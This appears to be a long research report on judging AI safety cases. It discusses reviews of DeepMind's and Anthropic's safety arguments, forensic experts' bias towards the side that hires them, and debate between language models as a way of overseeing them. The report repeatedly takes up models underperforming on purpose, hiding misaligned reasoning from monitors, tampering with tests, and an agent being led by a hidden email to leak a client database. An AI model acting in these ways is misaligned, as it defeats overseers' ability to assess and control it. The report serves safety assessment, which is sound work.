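The two sets of tests also shared a weakness. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was underperforming on purpose, or if the testers failed to draw out its full ability, both sets of scores were too low. DeepMind acknowledged this doubt for each set. This weakens the margin of safety that the case seemed to gain by requiring the model to lack only one of the two abilities. The reasoning is also circular, because a model needs some situational awareness to underperform strategically, and the tests can rule out situational awareness only if the model isn't underperforming strategically.

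### The three counter-cases

None of the counter-cases tries to show that severe harm will happen. They are arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion as worded.

The counter-case on evaluations includes both the doubts about the tests and a broader objection that DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and never argued that these alone are enough for so serious a claim. Engineers in other safety-critical fields combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment.

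The first objection to the human oversight argument is that DeepMind described the oversight only in general terms, so readers couldn't tell who would review the model's work or how quickly anyone could intervene. The comparison with employees is also weak, because an AI system can work faster than a person, produce more than reviewers can read, and make the same mistake in many copies at once.

The last counter-case is that good test results aren't enough without evidence about the company. The company might update the model after testing it. The testing software might contain errors, or the model might have tampered with it. The company might overrule the people responsible for safety for commercial reasons, or those people might not be competent to judge the results. This is the counter-case the office agent's developer is most likely to overlook, since almost everything in its table concerns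 the product.

### How much the review shows

The reviewers praised DeepMind for arguing that the model lacked an ability, which avoided the harder task of proving that the model's goals were good. They also praised it for presenting the argument clearly, publishing its tests and being unusually open about possible weaknesses. DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list.

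How serious the gaps are depends on what the case was for, and the reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5. The model card cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a release decision. If the case was only a research paper, some of their criticisms, such as that it lacks a formal list of hazards, are irrelevant.

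It is also hard to tell how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. Bloomfield is a co-author, so the review is partly a demonstration of his own method. The reviewers say that many of the concerns came up in their initial reading, though they had just studied the method by then. In the later steps, they never developed a few early doubts, including the objection that the case covers what the model can do but not what it tends to do. Several people reading the case independently might have achieved much of the benefit with far less effort.

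### Reviews with more access

METR had much more access when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about sabotage. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, an internal review and other unpublished evidence, and answered questions in writing and in calls. METR also asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, then sought interviews with employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview when it published, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

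The checklist provided the best evidence that access matters. Anthropic had argued, partly from the model's written reasoning, that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably conceal its plans on complex tasks. This argument is weaker if training has penalised bad reasoning, because the model may have learned to hide such reasoning. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer with only the published report could hardly have discovered the problem.

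Over successive drafts, METR's list of issues shrank from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main remaining objection was that the model might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without any reasoning that a monitor could read.

The evaluators were more critical in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned earlier. They marked themselves "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment. They also objected that the main evidence for limits on the model's abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's staff.

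Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some of the answers removed or weakened an objection. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

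METR could still accept Anthropic's conclusion, partly because the model was already in public use. METR was judging whether the conclusion was true, while DeepMind's reviewers were judging whether the written case established its own conclusion. The office agent's assessor needs both judgements, because if version 1 is safe but the argument for its safety is weak, the developer can't reuse that argument for version 2.

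A review based on confidential access is also harder for readers to check. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the 2025 review before publication. METR says that Anthropic changed nothing, but readers can't examine the unpublished evidence, whereas anyone can compare the DeepMind review with the published case. For material that has to remain secret, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the developer say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers.

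### Safety cases for training runs

These reviews dealt with models already in use, but OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to models still in training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. On 29 September it proposed guidelines for this kind of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework, and the guidelines didn't cover deployment.

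By 18 November the commitment was firmer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. A review between stages is still weaker than a rule that no training run may continue without a safety case. The reviewers OpenAI names are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so this is not the kind of outside challenge that DeepMind's case received.

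A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. Tests on today's version are weak evidence about what another month of training will produce, so the case has to rely more on limits that hold whatever the model learns, such as having no internet connection. It should also specify in advance which test results would stop the run. OpenAI also relies more on containment during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment.

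### Leveson's objection

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that people who try to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends trying to show that it is unsafe instead. Barrett and colleagues used this approach in their review and consider it one of the most powerful ways to counter confirmation bias.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that authors have this bias whatever format they write in, and that a safety case at least gives critics something definite to attack. The DeepMind review supports the second point, since reviewers working mainly from published documents found ten defeaters that DeepMind hadn't listed.

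Another reply is to build the attack into the procedure, as Assurance 2.0 does with defeaters and counter-cases. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that reviewers assess the risks and the evidence themselves before reading the developer's assessment. They recommend listing the company as the author of the safety case, instead of named employees, because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism.

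But looking for defeaters isn't enough. DeepMind's researchers looked for reasons they might be wrong and found ten. They still concluded that the case would hold in the near future, without estimating how much risk the ten left or explaining why that risk was acceptable. If confirmation bias influenced them, it affected how they weighed the doubts more than whether they looked for them. The office agent's developer should therefore attach a risk estimate to every defeater it can't answer, and state what evidence would make it withdraw the claim.

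Critics can be biased too. A reviewer who sets out to break a safety case will nearly always find something, and a long list of defeaters doesn't show which ones should change the decision. None of these reviews included an estimate of how often such reviewers catch real errors or how often they reject sound cases. An assessor could measure both rates by planting errors in some safety cases and not in others, as researchers do with faults in models. In the office agent's safety case, a planted error might describe 100 variants of each of 3,000 templates as 300,000 unrelated tasks.

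## How opposing experts change the estimate and the decision

When a dispute about the office agent reaches a regulator or a court, each side usually brings its own expert. If the client database has leaked, the employer might call someone who thinks a leak was likely from the start, and the developer might call someone who thinks nobody could have expected it. The fact-finder (the judge, jury or panel that decides what is true) then hears two estimates that are far apart. Part of the gap exists because each side chose an expert who already agreed with it. Part may come from adversarial allegiance, in which an expert's opinion drifts towards the side that hired them. The disagreement can also change how much the fact-finder believes either expert.

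### How the parties choose their experts

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a hidden email will make the agent send out the client database within a year:

> 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 2%, 3%, 8%, 30%

The median of the ten experts' estimates is 1%. If the developer calls the most reassuring expert and the employer calls the most alarming one, the court hears 0.01% and 30%. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, but neither figure is close to what most of the experts think. The midpoint, 15%, is higher than nine of the ten estimates. The geometric mean of the two experts' odds gives about 0.65%, but it is near the median only by luck, because one very low estimate can greatly reduce it.

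A party that can afford to consult more experts will find more extreme ones. Suppose experts' estimates of the probability of harm follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on 1%, with a standard deviation of a factor of 3. The lowest of ten estimates will typically be about 0.2%, and the lowest of a hundred about 0.06%. It therefore helps to ask each side how many experts it approached before finding the one it presents.

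Experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists which parties they would do evaluations for in death penalty cases. About 68% would work for any of the defence, the prosecution or the court, and 20% would refuse all three. Another 9% would refuse only the prosecution, and nobody would refuse only the defence. Those who would refuse only the prosecution supported the death penalty less than those who would work for anyone (2.0 compared with 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 9). The survey doesn't show which cases the psychologists actually accept, but something similar could easily happen with AI if researchers who distrust the industry refuse to testify for developers.

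Experts' willingness to testify for a side can give some information about whether that side is right. McAuliff and Arter (2016) asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a child. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, the experts were more willing to testify for the side that the evidence favoured. If a developer approached forty experts and only one would defend its claim, that would be a reason to doubt the claim, but the court normally sees only the expert who agreed.

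### Whether experts drift towards the side that hired them

Real cases can't easily separate allegiance from selection because lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) therefore used a deception in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, which Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk-assessment tools if they would return three weeks later to score case files for $100 each. The 108 who returned met a lawyer for 15 minutes, who told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same three sex offenders, and only four guessed that the case wasn't real.

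This is a close parallel to judging an AI system in advance, because the experts were using files and scoring rules to assess how someone was likely to behave in future. On the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits, those who thought they worked for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher. The researchers express such gaps as

$$d = \frac{\text{prosecution average} - \text{defence average}}{\text{standard deviation among experts on the same side}}$$

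The largest gap between prosecution and defence experts' scores was $d = 0.85$. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, and Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. Some of that difference may come from experts' inaccuracy rather than allegiance, a possibility Mossman examined in *When Forensic Examiners Disagree* (2013) by simulating thousands of pairs of evaluations. If three points correspond to a $d$ of 0.85, the standard deviation on each side was about 3.5 points. Without allegiance, the prosecution expert's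 score would then be more than six points higher about 11% of the time. On this rough calculation, allegiance raised the figure from 11% to 29%, still a large effect for a 15-minute meeting.

The experts didn't recognise the bias in themselves. When the researchers sent them their scores, public-sector experts thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, and older experts suspected younger ones. An assessor will therefore learn little by asking an expert whether the fee has influenced the estimate.

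Studies of real cases found similar gaps. In proceedings over whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences, experts for the state gave higher PCL-R scores than experts for the defence, with a $d$ above 0.83, according to *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct*. In an earlier study that Palo Alto University describes, opposing experts had an agreement coefficient of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement is ordinary unreliability. In *Reliability of Risk Assessment Measures Used in Sexually Violent Predator Proceedings*, Miller, Otto and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.60 for the PCL-R and 0.78 for the Static-99, a more standardised tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. The gaps in real cases also reflect both experts' allegiance to the side that hired them and the way each side selects its experts.

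In Murrie's experiment, the side experts were assigned to affected their Static-99 scores less than their PCL-R scores, which is a good reason to write down what counts as an unauthorised action before anyone tests the office agent. But experts who agree on a score can still present it differently. Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 evaluators on how they report Static-99R scores. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* reports that those who usually worked for the defence preferred the comparison group with the lowest reoffending rates, a five-year horizon and a statement of the uncertainty. Those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred a high-risk comparison group and a ten-year horizon.

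Experts could do the same with the office agent's 300,000 clean test tasks. The agent takes 50 actions per task and handles 200,000 tasks a day. The developer's expert could correctly say that the failure rate is below 1 in 5 million actions, while the employer's expert could correctly say that the test can't rule out two unauthorised actions every day.

### Weaker results in later experiments

Later experiments show that experts don't always favour the side that hired them. McAuliff and Arter randomly told experts that the prosecution or the defence had hired them, and varied how leading the police interview with a child was. The experts planned to emphasise points that helped their own side when the interview was fairly good, but not when it was blatantly bad. (The headline of the university's summary reverses this result.) Even with the better interview, the experts' side did not significantly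 affect their ratings of the child's accuracy or the interview's quality.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a similar pattern with 159 German participants, most of them students, who judged whether an accusation of child abuse was credible. Those who thought the alleged victim's lawyer had hired them rated the accusation about 27 out of 100 on average, and those who thought they worked for the defence rated it about 20. The hiring party's effect on these ratings was not statistically significant ($p = 0.060$), but its effect on which evidence participants chose as most important was narrowly significant ($p = 0.047$). The study had fewer than the planned 206 participants and could have missed a modest effect. Otzipka and Volbert also report that only one of two earlier experiments using the same materials succeeded in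 inducing allegiance.

Half of the participants listed the evidence and checked each item against three competing explanations. This structured method had no significant effect on their ratings or on the evidence they emphasised. A developer's expert who fills in a careful table of hypotheses may therefore be as biased as one who doesn't.

The evidence for allegiance is good, but the size of the effect depends on the task, and it seems to need some room for judgement. The office agent's permission logs leave little room, because they show whether a user had the right to open a file. Deciding whether 3,000 test templates resemble customers' work leaves much more, so an assessor should expect the experts to disagree there.

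### Whether conflict makes the fact-finder more discerning

Opposing experts are supposed to help the fact-finder see which evidence is weak. That requires sensitivity, meaning that the fact-finder believes sound evidence more than flawed evidence. General scepticism lowers belief in both and can leave the fact-finder making just as many mistakes. This invented example has 50 sound reports and 50 flawed ones:

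| | Sound reports believed | Flawed reports believed | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 35 | 30 | 45 |
| Opposing expert causes scepticism | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Opposing expert improves sensitivity | 35 | 15 | 30 |

Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, found that an opposing expert made mock jurors doubt all the expert testimony without making them better at noticing flaws. They gave the jurors a written trial transcript and varied the quality of the research that the defence expert relied on. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard testimony, or one who criticised the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read an opposing expert's testimony returned more guilty verdicts, whether or not the defence research was sound and whether or not the opposing expert had discussed its methods.

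A party that benefits from doubt may therefore gain by calling almost any expert. General doubt about the experts hurts the office agent's developer if the developer has to convince a regulator before release, but helps the developer if an injured client has to prove in court that the agent was dangerous.

Judges may not be much better than jurors at spotting flaws in research. In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera summarises a survey that she and McAuliff published in 2000. They showed some judges a valid study and others a study with faults such as a missing control group. The judges were equally likely to admit either as evidence. Lawyers had similar difficulty. Experts did identify the flaws when researchers asked them to testify against a colleague's faulty study, so finding the flaws is less of a problem than getting the fact-finder to use them. This is worrying for AI because Summerfield and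 colleagues criticised studies of scheming for lacking control groups.

### Cross-examination and discussion

Kovera also reports a 1999 experiment in which cross-examination didn't make jurors more sensitive to flaws. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) reports a more encouraging result when jurors could discuss what they had heard. Thirty-two juries of six students listened to a recorded trial in which a worker claimed that chemicals at his workplace had given him cancer. One expert relied on a sound study of rats, and the other on a study without a control group or peer review.

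Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, fees and past testimony. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. The students rated each expert's credibility on a six-point scale before and after their discussion. This table gives the stronger expert's average rating minus the weaker expert's:

| Questions to the weaker expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
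|---|---|---|
| Credentials, fees and past testimony | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| The same, plus flaws in the study | 0.07 | 1.55 |

After hearing about the flaws, the students at first found the two experts almost equally credible, which fits the 1999 result. The large difference appeared only after the students had talked. Their trust in the stronger expert rose as their trust in the weaker one fell, so they were sensitive to the difference between the experts and not just sceptical of both.

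The evidence about verdicts is less clear. In Salerno and colleagues' statistical model, discussion made individual verdicts more accurate only when the jury had heard about the flaws. But average verdict scores rose by about 1.2 points on a 22-point scale in both conditions. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the better study. The students also deliberated for at most half an hour, less time than a real panel would have.

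This experiment is compatible with Levett and Kovera's, which tested the effect of adding an opposing expert. All of Salerno's juries heard two experts, and the researchers varied the questions. Together, the experiments suggest that the office agent's critics should give the panel a specific fault to discuss. "The 300,000 test tasks came from only 3,000 templates" is much more useful than "the developer paid this expert".

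Attacks on the person may still influence a jury. Juries that spent a larger share of their comments on matters such as credentials were more likely to choose the accurate verdict. Salerno and colleagues think this helped jurors who already favoured the better study to persuade the others. The result was barely significant ($p = 0.048$), and about 80% of comments on the experts concerned the substance of their testimony, so it is weak support for attacking an expert's fee.

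### Likeable experts

An expert's manner also matters. Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, had 218 people read testimony that a convicted murderer would probably be violent again. They varied whether the expert was friendly or arrogant, and whether the evidence was good or poor. The poor version came from a psychotherapist who had spent 30 minutes with the defendant and had modified the risk-assessment tool. These are the average ratings of persuasiveness out of 100:

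| | Likeable expert | Unlikeable expert |
|---|---|---|
| Better evidence | 84.5 | 72.8 |
| Poorer evidence | 62.7 | 47.9 |

Evidence quality mattered more than likeability, since the unlikeable expert with better evidence still scored ten points above the likeable one with poorer evidence. A second experiment, which included an expert with a neutral manner, suggested that people penalise unpleasant experts more than they reward pleasant ones. Likeability had no significant effect on whether people chose a death sentence or life in prison, though in the first experiment evidence quality had no significant effect either.

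Younan and Martire point out a problem with earlier studies of likeability, in which the likeable expert also made modest statements that admitted the possibility of error. Such statements are a sign of better evidence as well as likeability. Younan and Martire adapted materials from one of those studies, so some of this overlap may remain in their own. The effect of likeability also appeared with a written transcript, so it might also sway a regulator who reads the experts' reports instead of hearing them.

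### When two experts look like a divided field

Hearing one expert on each side can make a question look evenly contested when nearly all experts agree, an effect called false balance. In Kovera's experiments, jurors who heard opposing experts inferred that the scientific community had no consensus, and they also suspected the experts of being hired guns. Kovera attributes the jurors' scepticism partly to these two beliefs.

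A calculation shows why the existence of an opposing expert is such poor evidence of a divided field. If a share $q$ of all experts supports a party's position and the party consults $n$ of them at random, the chance that it finds at least one supporter is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

A party that consults 45 experts will find at least one who supports its position about 90% of the time if only 5% of experts hold that position, and almost always if half do. An opposing expert is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to appear when the field is evenly divided as when it is split 95 to 5. Someone who initially thought these two splits equally likely should, after seeing one opposing expert, raise the probability of an even split only from 50% to about 53%.

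Telling the fact-finder how many experts agree should help. Younan and Martire cite an earlier experiment in which mock jurors gave particular weight to whether other experts accepted a conclusion, and to the expert's impartiality and track record. But a count can also mislead, as it would have in METR's trial of AI coding tools, where the typical expert forecast was in the wrong direction.

### How far this applies to disputes about AI

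The experiments in this section all used criminal or civil cases. The experts were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, and most of the mock jurors were students or online volunteers. Applying the results to AI is therefore an inference, which is stronger for some results than for others.

The argument about selection applies to AI almost unchanged, because it requires only that the parties can choose their experts and that experts differ. Selection may be easier in AI, where many researchers have published their views on how dangerous the technology is. The experts in Murrie's forensic experiments all had the same files, whereas a developer's expert may see internal test results that the opposing expert never gets. Before blaming a gap between the experts on bias, the fact-finder should ask whether both had the same evidence. Courts can also appoint a neutral expert or have the opposing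 experts testify together.

Allegiance probably affects experts on AI too, since they also predict behaviour from incomplete records and are often paid by someone with a stake in the answer. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, so nobody can use a $d$ of 0.85 on a psychopathy checklist to work out how much to adjust an estimate that the office agent will leak a database. Experts on AI can often settle a disagreement by running the agent on another thousand tasks, which nobody can do with an offender. Allegiance could still affect the choice of tasks unless both experts agreed on it first.

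Researchers could measure the effect directly by repeating Murrie's experiment with AI evaluators. They would give every evaluator the same transcripts of the office agent at work, tell half that the developer was paying them and half that an injured client was, and compare the estimated failure rates.

The results on jurors are the hardest to apply, because a regulator's technical staff know more about testing than a 19-year-old student does, and they can take weeks over a decision and ask for more data. But Kovera's results on judges are a reason not to assume that professional experience is enough. A regulator could test whether an opposing expert's comments help its own staff by planting flaws in reports and adding the comments to only some of the reports.

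## Ways of hearing experts who disagree

Suppose the developer's expert says the office agent takes an unauthorised action in 1 of 1,000,000 tasks, and the employer's expert says 1 in 1,000. The developer's claim of at most 1 in 100,000 is true if the first expert is right and false if the second is. The simple average of the two estimates is about 1 in 2,000, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 in 32,000. Anyone using either rule would therefore reject the claim without learning why the experts disagree. Several procedures are meant to uncover those reasons or to reduce the bias in what the experts say.

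### Joint statements and concurrent evidence

Kovera describes a two-stage procedure. Before the hearing, the opposing experts meet without their lawyers and write a joint report listing where they agree and disagree. The judge treats the agreed points as settled. At the hearing, the experts testify together on the remaining points, question each other, and then take questions from the judge and the lawyers. This second stage is called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing".

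The joint report helps prevent selective presentation. In the last section, one expert drew a reassuring figure from 300,000 clean tasks and another drew an alarming one from the same tasks. In a joint report, they would have to sign a single statement that included both figures.

The practice began in Australia. According to Edmond (2009), judges there wanted to make experts less partisan, narrow their disagreements, and make civil cases more efficient. Two courts in Manchester completed a pilot of the method in 2012. *Experts in hot water* (Solon, 2012) describes the judge chairing a debate between the experts on the main issues. This should help in a technical dispute because an expert can challenge a mistake that a lawyer wouldn't notice.

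Experiments have been less encouraging. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and advanced doctoral students assess whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Those on the prosecution side rated the defendant as much more responsible than those on the defence side ($d = 1.87$), whether they testified separately or together. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen defence expert about 91% of the time. The joint report didn't bring the two sides closer, and the gap didn't shrink as the case went on.

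Perillo and colleagues sorted participants into sides by their existing attitudes, so the gap includes what the experts already believed as well as any drift towards the client. A conversation with an opponent may do little to change long-held beliefs. The study also began with only 93 participants and had 48 left at the testimony stage, too few to rule out a moderate effect of testifying together.

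Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, tested concurrent expert testimony on 150 people from a jury pool. It made the experts who favoured the defence seem more credible, but it didn't improve understanding of the testimony or change verdicts. People's existing attitudes to the insanity defence had more influence than the format.

Both experiments dealt with criminal responsibility, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. They don't show whether the method would help a judge or regulator in a dispute about software logs. In such a dispute, the joint report may be more useful than the joint testimony, since it takes little more than a few days of the experts' time. The main risk is that an expert gives up a sound objection in order to reach agreement. The assessor can reduce that risk by asking the experts why they disagree on each point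 and what test result would change each expert's mind.

### Neutral and blinded experts

A court can also appoint its own expert or have the parties share one. Pepper, an Australian judge, lists both among the methods that the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales has used. A neutral expert has no client to please, and neither side can search many candidates for the most extreme opinion. But neutral experts still have their own views. Perillo and colleagues studied court-appointed experts, among others, and concluded that experts' initial leanings persisted whatever the method of testimony. In the experiment by Krauss and colleagues, having the court appoint the experts didn't change verdicts.

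A stronger objection is that appointing one neutral expert can hide a real disagreement. The ten experts in the last section put the chance of a database leak at anywhere from 0.01% to 30%. A court that appoints one of them at random has a 40% chance of picking someone who gave one of the two lowest or two highest estimates, and it would have no way of knowing that the ten estimates differ by as much as a factor of 3,000. If the court appoints three and uses their middle estimate, the chance that this estimate comes from one of those four experts falls to about 13%. Appointing three experts costs more, but the court also sees how far apart their estimates are.

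Blinding is meant to keep experts from favoring the side that hired them, while still letting each side obtain its own opinion. An intermediary sends the file to an expert without revealing who is paying. This should prevent the kind of bias that a 15-minute meeting with a lawyer produced in Murrie's experiment. A party could still consult several blinded experts and present only the one it likes, so the intermediary should report how many opinions the party obtained.

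Experts may also be able to tell who the client is from the file if one side's lawyers selected the documents. *Empirical Test of Adversarial Allegiance* (2024), a master's thesis, uses a design that could measure this. Some of its 82 participants read only a police interrogation, while others also read material from the prosecution or the defence. An assessor could give some experts only the agent's test logs and others the logs with the developer's covering memo, to see how far the memo changes their estimates.

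### The science court

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a separate institution for scientific disputes that affect public policy. Advocates for each side would state their factual claims to a panel of scientists and challenge the other side's. The panel members would come from neighbouring fields, so they could understand the evidence but would not already have taken a side. They would publish a judgement on the facts and leave the policy decision to elected officials.

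The aim was to stop experts from presenting their policy preferences as facts. For the office agent, the panel could decide whether a terminal command can send a file without passing through the permission filter, but it would not decide whether 100 unauthorised actions a day are acceptable.

An American government task force recommended trying out a science court in 1976, but no national one followed, so the idea has no track record. Critics doubt that facts and values separate so neatly. For example, the agent's failure rate depends on what counts as an unauthorised action, and that definition reflects a choice about which harms matter. A formal verdict could also remain in place after its evidence is out of date, especially in AI, where a developer may replace the model before the panel reports. A regulator could still use the most useful part of the idea by putting narrow factual questions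 to a small technical panel and publishing the answers.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, experts who disagree design tests together, which is meant to stop each side from running only the studies that suit it. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe the method in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports an attempt to apply it to whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a question nobody can test yet.

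The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all experts in the field. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's forecast for 2100. These questions would usually have an answer by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

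| Median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said the changes in their views were not due to arguments made during the project. Each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well.

To find a good crux, the participants needed to know how much an answer would change a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a forecaster who puts the risk at 3% and would leave it there after a deadly cyberattack. For her, the question has no value. Suppose instead that an attack, which she considers 15% likely, would raise her forecast to 10%. Her forecast without an attack must then be about 1.8%, so that the two average to 3%. On average, the answer would change her forecast by

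$$0.15 \times 7 + 0.85 \times 1.2 \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating a typical pair. Economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, so an answer that persuades one group may not interest the other.

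Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

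The groups were small, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, referred some of the concerned participants. The result is a good reason not to expect discussion alone to settle a dispute when the decisive evidence is years away, though it doesn't show that experts never persuade each other. It also shows where the participants disagree, and most of their 2030 questions will provide some evidence about whose short-term forecasts were better.

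### Debate between language models

AI researchers have also tried having two language models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than the models do. The researchers hope that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves if one system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two models with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds. For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions. These are the judges' accuracy rates:

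| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, accuracy rose in debates but fell with a single adviser. A single adviser with the wrong answer could leave out the passages that contradicted it, but in a debate the opponent had a reason to quote them.

Quotations were useful because a program checked each one against the story and marked exact matches as verified, so the judge could trust them. Without quotations, language-model judges were less accurate, since a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. These judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. But in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had used evidence poorly.

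In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with language models as judges. Debate was better than a single adviser on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate was clearly better when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but made little or no difference on the other tasks.

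Later studies have looked more closely at who the judge is. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title by testing human judges with strong and differing beliefs about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't help. Guessing would give 50%, so debate did correct people's judgements, but they remained far from reliable. The result may be so much lower than the 88% in the earlier experiment partly because these debaters had no hidden text to quote. The earlier judges had also received training, and the researchers had kept only the better ones.

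In the same study, debate had mixed effects on language-model judges. When the models started with no assigned belief, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but no other model improved significantly, and one small model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers assigned the models a starting belief that was wrong half the time, debate significantly improved GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though only to about 60%. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. For people, independent votes weighted by confidence were the most accurate, at 65.3%, and group discussion after the debate did not help. Salerno's mock juries did benefit from discussion, so a regulator's panel could record private votes first and then discuss the case.

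*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes an explanation for the mixed results. One model answered a coding or logic problem, another criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a correct answer, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single criticism gave most of the benefit and takes less computation than a full debate.

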